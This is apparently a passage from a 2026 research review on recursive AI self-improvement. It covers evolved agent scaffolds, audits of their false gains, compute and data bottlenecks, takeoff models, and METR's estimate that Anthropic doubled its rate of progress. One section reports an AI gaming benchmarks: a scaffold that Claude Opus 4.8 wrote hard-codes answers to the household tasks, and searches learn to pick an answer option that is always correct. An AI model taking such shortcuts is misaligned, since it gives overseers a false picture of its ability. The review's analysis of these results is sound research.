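| Agents tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score so far | 50% | 54% | 58% | 62% | 67% |

The record score rises by 8 points over the first five agents and by 4 over the next ten. These false gains would be half as large with 200 tasks per agent, and smaller still if the agents' errors overlapped.

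In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored higher. When a loop used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good and used 16 questions, its scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On unused questions, its accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

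Luck may also stop a search early. If one version scores well by chance, a better successor can score lower, and the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this but did not isolate the cause. Their remedy is to score the first and last versions on 64 questions that the loop never used. This removes the bias on average but leaves a typical error of about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

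Retests of whole scaffolds have given similar results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* compared scaffolds found by automated search with a majority vote over repeated answers to mathematics competition problems. Those scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on the following year's problems, while majority voting lost about 5%. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that shuffling the order of tasks turned an expected 1.5% gain from agents' written memories into a 4.5% loss.

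Testing on new tasks does not catch every false gain, because new tasks may contain the same shortcuts as the old ones. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, therefore also disabled any shortcuts they found in the evolved scaffold, and gave the starting scaffold as much computing power as the evolved one used. They examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 showed a significant gain. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computing power explained 14%. The remaining third is an upper limit on real improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

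In one case, the evolved scaffold solved every household task in a text-based simulator without ever calling its model. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the scaffold for a much smaller model, had filled it with fixed rules, such as where to look for a tomato. In a mathematics test, the same unusual answer option was correct every time it appeared, and all three search methods learned to pick it. One small model then correctly answered all 53 new questions that included that option, but only 22 of the other 71.

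Repairing software leaves less room for such tricks. In the five combinations with a significant gain on SWE-bench Verified, about 90% of the gain remained on average after both corrections. But two of those five evolved scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on new tasks, so part of the remaining gain was probably luck or overfitting that the audit missed.

### Stronger models, harder tasks and longer runs

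Researchers usually test a stronger model by putting it into a finished scaffold, as the DGM team did. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes a scaffold that evolved around a Qwen model and raised its success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 93.6% in the same scaffold. Many of Qwen's remaining failures were therefore due to the model, though a better scaffold might have prevented some. To show that Qwen's limits had also stopped the scaffold from improving, researchers would have to restart the search for scaffold edits with the stronger model and see whether new edits helped.

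In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), an evolved scaffold helped a small model finish more plans but hardly improved the plans themselves. The model delivered a finished plan on 88% of tasks, up from 59%, mostly because it got stuck in loops less often. Its average score rose by about 0.14, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 on tasks where it delivered a plan with both the earlier scaffold and the evolved one.

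A shortage of solvable tasks cannot explain why SICA and the DGM slowed near 50% on SWE-bench Verified, since newer models in a simple scaffold have solved 97% of the benchmark. Such a shortage is a more plausible explanation for the slowdown in runs that ended above 90%.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested evolved scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On new tasks, the evolved scaffolds averaged 63.2%, the same as the starting scaffold. In a separate comparison on the full benchmark, a single attempt at each task with the original scaffold scored 68.2%. Evolving the scaffold scored 67.4%, while using the same budget to attempt each task five times and let the model choose its best answer scored 72.3%.

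The team then used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 with the same number of moves when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during a game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. This supports the idea that scaffolds can help more on harder tasks. But the agents also adapted to one game at a time and received much more frequent feedback, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

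*Evo-Bench* (2026) reports that extending the search time from 24 to 48 hours raised the overall scores of both models tested. GLM-5.2 made most of its validation gain by 36 hours and then levelled off, while Qwen3.7-Max improved almost steadily.

### Scaffold gains compared with newer models

The scaffold's share of a gain can depend on whether the scaffold or the model is changed first. In the Qwen and Gemini example, success rose from 29.2% for Qwen in the original scaffold to 93.6% for Gemini in the evolved one, a gain of 64.4 points. Changing the scaffold first adds 48.8 points, and then changing the model adds 15.6. Gemini scores 84.4% in the original scaffold, so changing the model first adds 55.2 points and then changing the scaffold adds only 9.2. Neither order is more correct, so the scaffold's share can be given as either 76% or 14%.

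A fairer comparison over time keeps one simple scaffold and changes the model. mini-SWE-agent gives a model a command line and no other tools, and its core loop is about 100 lines of code. Vals AI (2026) used it to test dozens of models in *SWE-bench Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the first half of 2025, solved 54.4% of the 500 tasks. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 69.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November, solved 76.4%. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%. Better models added about 43 points in roughly a year and a half, without any search for a better scaffold.

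Elaborate scaffolds made a large difference at the start of this period, when OpenHands solved more than twice as many tasks as the DGM's crude starting agent with the same model. By late 2025 their advantage over a good minimal scaffold was much smaller. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions to mini-SWE-agent to write new tools while working on a task. After every step, the agent prompts the model to consider whether another tool would help. It might write a search tool for one bug and a program that reads library records for another. The agent needs no search for a better scaffold beforehand and starts each task afresh.

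| Model | mini-SWE-agent | More elaborate scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% (Live-SWE-agent) | +3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% (Live-SWE-agent) | +3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% (Live-SWE-agent) | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% (Live-SWE-agent) | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) | −6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) | −2.8 |

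The first four rows come from Xia and colleagues and the last two from Vals AI. Live-SWE-agent scored higher in all four of its comparisons. Each gain is within the sampling error for 500 tasks, but together they make a small benefit likely. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, did worse than the minimal scaffold with the same models. However, Codex cost about half as much per task and Claude Code about a third as much, so they may have done less work on each one.

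HGM's longest search brought GPT-5 mini to 61.4%, about the same as the model scored with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold written by humans. That combination solved 59.8% of tasks in Xia and colleagues' test and 60.8% in Vals AI's.

Some of the 43 points may reflect memory instead of skill. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks in total, so it must have solved at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit had found faulty. Either many of the faults were easier to get around than OpenAI thought, or the model's training data included the fixes. This problem affects the scaffold comparisons less because they use the same model on both sides, but their scores are still hard to compare across testers. For GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, Xia and colleagues report 65.0% and Vals AI reports 69.0%. The benchmark's maintainers warn that scores from the first and second major versions of mini-SWE-agent are not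 necessarily comparable.

Vals AI has stopped testing new models on SWE-bench Verified because scores are close to the maximum. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human-designed scaffold with almost 7,000 lines of code solved 43.6%. The choice of scaffold did not matter much more on Pro than on Verified.

### Whether better models still need evolved scaffolds

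A stronger model needs less help with ordinary work. Ding and colleagues measured no gain when Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve its own scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a scaffold evolved for GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.8 points overall but lowered it by 10.5 points on one project, where Sonnet had already solved 84.2% of the tasks. The scaffold may have included steps that helped GPT-5.4 but hindered Sonnet.

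Strong models gain less from a scaffold partly because they have fewer failures left to fix. The evolved scaffold added 48.8 points for Qwen and 9.2 for Gemini, but it removed 69% of Qwen's failures and 59% of Gemini's. By share of failures removed, it helped Gemini, the stronger model, almost as much as Qwen.

Stronger models are also better at writing scaffolds. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that the stronger model in each family it tested gained more from rewriting its own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models, ended 9.2 points below its starting score. It had shortened the record of earlier steps, which deleted information it needed and made its runs longer. Luna misinterpreted the longer runs as useless repetition and shortened the record further. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) found that a frontier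 model could design its own improvement process. A medium model did better with steps people had designed, and a weak one could not work without them.

Live-SWE-agent seemed to show the same pattern on a sample of 50 tasks. Letting GPT-5 nano write its own tools cut its score from 44% to 14%, because it often got stuck in a loop, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 62% to 76%. On all 500 tasks, however, Claude gained 4.8 points instead of 14, and GPT-5 mini, which had lost two points on the sample, gained 3.2. The harm to GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, was too large to be luck, but there is little evidence that gains keep growing with ability among the stronger models.

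Better models probably make some scaffold improvements unnecessary and others possible. A current model does not need a search to discover that it should edit a few lines instead of a whole file. It may still need tools for an unfamiliar game, but it is better able to write them. A scaffold can also help a model work within practical limits. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to about 20,000 tokens (short pieces of words) at a time. A scaffold that shortened old tool outputs and responded to stalled work raised the number of complete repairs from 43 to 72 out of 169. A model that could handle more text at once would need that help less.

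### *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that if scaffolds can still add new abilities, checking whether a model's weights have changed is not enough to tell whether an AI system has become more capable. The "checkpoint" in the title is a saved version of a model's weights.

They start from a loop that revises its own work and can reach only a fixed set of changes. Let V₀ be the quality of the work at the start, B the best quality that those changes can produce, and ηₜ the gain in round t. All the gains together cannot exceed the room available:

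η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the score starts at 50% and the ceiling is 80%, the loop can make at most 30 one-point gains. Any further gains must be smaller and eventually shrink towards zero.

Rewriting the scaffold might raise B. For example, an agent could write a script that runs tests in isolation, and later rounds could use it to check repairs that the agent couldn't check before. Gains might then pick up again while the model stays frozen. The model would still set a final ceiling that no scaffold could lift, so returns would eventually have to shrink. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make clear that they are assuming both that rewriting enlarges the set of reachable changes and that a final ceiling exists.

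AI companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a large gain from a rewritten scaffold could come between assessments. This practical concern is reasonable even if the final ceiling exists, because nobody knows how far above current performance it is. The inequality is less informative about takeoff, because it applies to any score that cannot pass 100%.

In one experiment, 30 agents revised their repairs to 55 software faults over four rounds. The agents were five runs of each of six set-ups, which used two Claude models. More than half of the agents failed on each of 23 tasks (42%), so a majority vote would have got those tasks wrong. There was at least one task that none of the agents solved. Adding more agents of the same kind therefore would not have helped much, though agents built on models from different companies might fail on different tasks.

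The average gain in the share of tests passed also shrank, from 15.6 points to 6.8 and then 2.9 for the stronger model. But the average included tasks the agents had already solved, which left no room for improvement, and the remaining tasks were harder. The agents also kept the same scaffold throughout, so the experiment could not show whether rewriting it would have raised the gains again.

The team also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The amount of code changed usually fell as a session went on, but a similar decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from before programmers used AI. Large early changes followed by smaller corrections may just be how people and machines edit code.

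Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a decisive experiment but have not run it. Researchers would keep one model frozen and give it four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each scaffold would be used on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, continuing even after a task is solved. They would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share stayed the same with every scaffold, the scaffolds would not be expanding the range of tasks the model can solve. If rewriting the scaffold does expand that range, the share should level off with the first three scaffolds but could rise again during a run with the fourth.

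Existing results differ on whether agents do better when they can change their scaffold. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could rewrite its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. On Terminal-Bench, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that revised their answers in a fixed scaffold solved 87.1% of tasks at least once in five attempts, while agents whose scaffold evolved between attempts solved 79.0%.

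## Compute, data and waiting time as limits, 2025 and 2026

Training a new model can raise the limit that a frozen model sets on improvement, but it takes chips, data and time. Many people who doubt a hard takeoff argue that a shortage of one of these would slow recursive self-improvement even if AI did all the thinking.

### Researchers and chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company gained ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, the speed-up would depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

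Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For two equally important inputs, a standard formula is

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here R is research effort, L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments, all starting at 1. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour alone can raise R only up to a limit. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(L·E).

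| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even when labour and chips are complements, research may speed up a good deal before a shortage of chips limits it. With σ at 0.8, it could become up to 16 times as fast. The rows also differ much less for a tenfold rise in labour than for a thousandfold one, so experience with modest changes is a poor guide to the effect of a sudden, very large increase in AI researchers.

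Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to the cost of researchers. If companies shift strongly towards whichever input has become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. Labour and computing came out as substitutes in the baseline version, but as complements in a second version that accounted for the rising cost of full-scale experiments as leading models grow. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

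The two versions differ over how much compute a useful experiment needs. Suppose software efficiency doubles while the stock of chips stays fixed. If researchers can test ideas on models of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Better software then eases the shortage of chips as fast as it adds AI researchers, and σ matters much less. But if each idea needs a full-sized training run, the chips support no more runs than before.

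Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of leading models. Small experiments may therefore miss part of an idea's value, which weakens Eth and Davidson's reply that AI researchers could get by with smaller, better-designed experiments.

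A company can also buy more chips. Better AI attracts revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can help sustain an acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But they expect the economic loop to be slower than the software loop, and a takeoff lasting a few months would be over before a new chip factory could open. Buying chips is therefore more likely to support acceleration over several years than a hard takeoff.

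World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* considers bottlenecks across the whole economy. In its simplest model, growth becomes fully explosive when AI automates 13% of tasks. That threshold applies only if slow progress in human-only tasks never holds back the rest. Otherwise, each extra AI worker adds less than the one before, but automating new tasks fast enough can offset the loss.

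### Data and the tasks that AI can check

More chips cannot supply information that the training data lacks. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's August 2026 paper, gives as examples knowledge that people cannot put into words and knowledge of a particular context. An AI could be very intelligent and still lack skills for which it had no training data.

Cunningham and colleagues also list data as a possible bottleneck, but cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has helped models get more from the data they have. AI can also generate practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Much of the recent progress has come from training on such problems.

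The supply of checkable problems helps less with other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide AI ability into narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad ability, which matters to the economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into self-improvement. AI could keep getting better at optimising AI software while its other skills improved slowly, although the narrow gains might eventually spread to those skills. That would be a software intelligence explosion without a hard takeoff, which requires general ability far above human level.

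*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is itself one of the checkable fields, and compares it to mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects models to find many easy advances in AI research through the same mix of persistence and wide knowledge, and says that AIs already work at about ten times human speed.

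The comparison holds best for work whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as speeding up code. A proof stays correct at any scale, but the gains from a training method tested on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He rejects the view that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

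### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of chips and data, the loop has to wait for each round to finish. The growth equation dI/dt = c·I^p leaves out this wait, so Ord instead treats self-improvement as a series of separate rounds:

Iₙ₊₁ = Iₙ + f(Iₙ)

Iₙ is ability after n rounds, and f gives the gain from the next round. Each round's end date is the sum of the generation times up to that point.

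Suppose the generation time is fixed at three months and each round adds the square of current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months. Ability grows much faster than exponentially but is still finite at every date. The continuous equation with the same starting rate and p = 2 would reach infinity after three months.

Now suppose that the gain is fixed and the generation time shrinks. Every round adds 1. The first takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the round before it. The total time in months is

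6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12

Infinitely many rounds fit into a year, so ability passes every finite level before the year ends. But after 20 rounds, with about thirty seconds left, ability is only 21.

Ord proves that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the total time is infinite, even huge gains cannot compensate. The total can be infinite even when generation times shrink toward zero. For example, if successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit.

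This leaves room for growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. The continuous equation can also produce such growth, for example when dI/dt = I·log I, but only for a narrow range of formulas. If each round takes some minimum time, all growth faster than exponential is of this kind. For example, if ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year and still be finite at every later date.

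Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each generation of self-improvement. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing better pretraining takes months. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, but he expects the gains from scaffolds alone to run out quickly.

On one path Ord considers plausible, growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a faster exponential when the rounds can get no shorter, and flattens as ability nears some ceiling. Suppose each round doubles ability, the first takes six months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, until rounds last one month. Growth accelerates for about four years, and ability doubles 17 times in that period. After that, ability doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase a year, until it nears the ceiling.

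A minimum generation time limits how many rounds of improvement can fit into a hard takeoff, though it does not rule one out. To reach a thousandfold gain in a year, each round would have to multiply ability by about 5.6 if rounds took three months, but would have to add only 14% if they took a week. In the loop through Gemini's training, in which AlphaEvolve took part, rounds last months. A hard takeoff therefore needs either very large gains from each new model or a long supply of improvements that companies can use without training a new one.

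### Friction inside AI companies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that a runaway loop would have to keep going by itself, make bigger improvements each time and avoid losing efficiency as it grew. He thinks friction will prevent this and expects progress to look more linear than exponential, even though AI is becoming central to AI research.

Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a better score is not always more useful. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He also says that AutoML, which aimed to automate the design of neural networks and caused excitement between 2017 and 2022, never changed his own work as a researcher.

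That history is a weak guide to current agents, which can write code, run experiments and read the results. Lambert accepts that these agents will do more than AutoML did. His stronger point is that leading researchers must make many ideas work together, and that success on one measure is poor evidence of that skill.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and not many could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI supervisors to have the same problem. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more produces repetition.

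He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If n agents can share a fraction f of the work equally, and the rest has to happen one step at a time, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

With f at 90%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast, 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 agents make it just under ten times as fast. But better AI may also increase f. If agents could share 99% of the work, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. Lambert's case for a lasting slowdown therefore requires some of the work to remain hard to divide or automate as models improve.

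Because of the same limit, AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speed-up cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the other parts of training. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

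Lambert's last source of friction is human control of money and chips. He thought a company was unlikely to leave billions of dollars of computing entirely to AI, but he did not consider this a large obstacle. This friction has weakened now that Google DeepMind's agents control part of the lab's computing budget, though people may still make most of the expensive decisions.

### Naam's estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three quantities.

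| Quantity | How the model measures it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | growth rate of software efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1 |
| Effect of AI ability on research | rise in research productivity for each extra point of AI ability | 9% |
| Effect of efficiency on AI ability | points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold | 6.5 |

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The return to research is the parameter r from earlier growth models. The other two quantities replace those models' assumption that AI labour doubles whenever efficiency doubles.

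With the values in the table, the strength of the loop is

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

With human labour and computing power held fixed, acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1. Exceeding 1 would require each point of AI ability to raise research productivity by about 15% instead of 9%. On this calculation, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger, so Cunningham and colleagues are much less pessimistic than Naam.

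The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are hard to turn into a figure for research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues describe another method, which gives much lower values. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI by γ, a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same model. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3.

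If running AI were a tenth of research spending, each point of ability would raise research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.1 to 0.2, a tenth to a fifth of what is needed. This matches Naam's range, but the one-tenth share is only an illustration, because no company has published the real figure. If the share were half and γ were 0.3, the loop would be almost strong enough.

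That share may be changing quickly, so an estimate based on last year's spending could soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the fraction of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency, staff and chips for experiments all roughly tripled each year. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages of development grows tenfold a year. With the other figures unchanged, that would raise the return to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to about 1.2, enough to sustain an acceleration. Counting the rapid growth in AI labour as research effort, however, would lower the return. It is therefore unclear from the available data which side of the threshold the loop is on.

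The index may also cover the wrong abilities for this question, which could matter a great deal. The loop depends on skill at AI research, and a general index could fail to reflect a rapid rise in that skill or overstate it because of progress in other abilities. Changing the index's units would make no difference, because the second and third quantities would change in opposite directions and leave the product the same.

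Ord points out that measurements over a limited range of AI ability cannot confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion, since returns may be higher or lower at greater levels of ability. The measurements are still useful evidence, but the trend in returns matters as well as their current value. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of AI ability on research has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

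In a note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors give their own view that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. They call the choice of figures very loose and a first draft. Their caution fits the evidence better than a confident estimate on either side would.

Naam's other reasons for doubt, as Smith summarises them, were that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that keeping up the pace would take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic found an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI.

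Smith also reports an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Progress can still accelerate under these conditions if spending rises fast enough. But an acceleration that depends on ever larger budgets is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than one that continues without additional people or chips.

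### Evidence that could change the debate

Cunningham and colleagues want to track how strong the loop is over time and estimate when its strength might pass 1. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI. They also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI. A rising share would strengthen the case for acceleration, especially if efficiency grew faster without a matching rise in other inputs.

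An experiment could address the dispute over chips by randomising research labour as well as computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The managers would need very good judgement to settle the matter, because in the formula for research effort, doubling labour alone raises R by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the two cases better, since R would rise by 80% in the first and more than fourfold in the second, but few managers have seen an increase that large.

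Ord suggests that leading companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. If these times fell from months to weeks and each round still brought large gains, a hard takeoff would become more plausible. If the times stopped falling, growth could still be fast, but further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per round.

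Naam says he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data. Lambert thinks the next stage would require AI to coordinate thousands of agents or discover something as important as reasoning models. Either achievement would count against his view that AI will speed up existing research without transforming it.

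## Acceleration measured inside AI companies, 2026

The scaffold experiments kept the model frozen, whereas AI companies use each model to help develop the next. Researchers and AI agents look for better training methods, the company trains a new model with more data and chips, and staff use that model to look for further improvements. Evidence from such a company bears more directly on takeoff, because a better model carries over into the next round. It is also harder to interpret, because data, chips, staff and methods all change together. The DGM team could repeat its search with a fixed editor to see how much of the gain disappeared, but nobody can rerun Anthropic's past year without Claude to make the same comparison.

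### Anthropic's automation figures

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. In an October securities filing, the company said that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

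Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work.

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. If the two code figures use the same measure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, but no one has suggested that Anthropic's models began improving five times as fast.

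The share of work Claude does measures speed even less directly. Suppose that writing code used to take a fifth of a researcher's time, and Claude now does 90% of it instantly. By Amdahl's law, the researcher finishes only 1.22 times as fast. If Claude instantly finished the 26% of research it leads and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast, but if Claude worked at a human pace, research might not speed up at all. The share can also understate the effect, because a project that people finish in half the time with Claude's help still counts as led by people.

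### How METR measured progress

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine the speed of progress directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equalled about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

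The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to try these models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR knew the date when most Anthropic employees could start using each model. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor months before it is released, or without ever being released.

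METR measured ability with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In a standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Raising its ability by one, two and three units brings the score to 73%, 88% and 95%. The percentage flattens although ability rises steadily, so the index avoids some of the false plateaus that a single benchmark produces. It still needs benchmarks hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and METR warned that Anthropic's were approaching saturation.

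*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes Anthropic's version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, the method fits two straight lines to ability over time and compares their slopes.

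### The estimates

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The company had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year.

| Basis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
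|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers pooled | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% range is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. The wider spread comes from changing how the analysis treats the distribution of task difficulty, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

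The lower pooled figure is another reason for caution, and METR offered two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, because that growth had not sped up along with ability. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them.

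AI still contributed mostly by helping people do the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. However, Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

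### The redacted evidence

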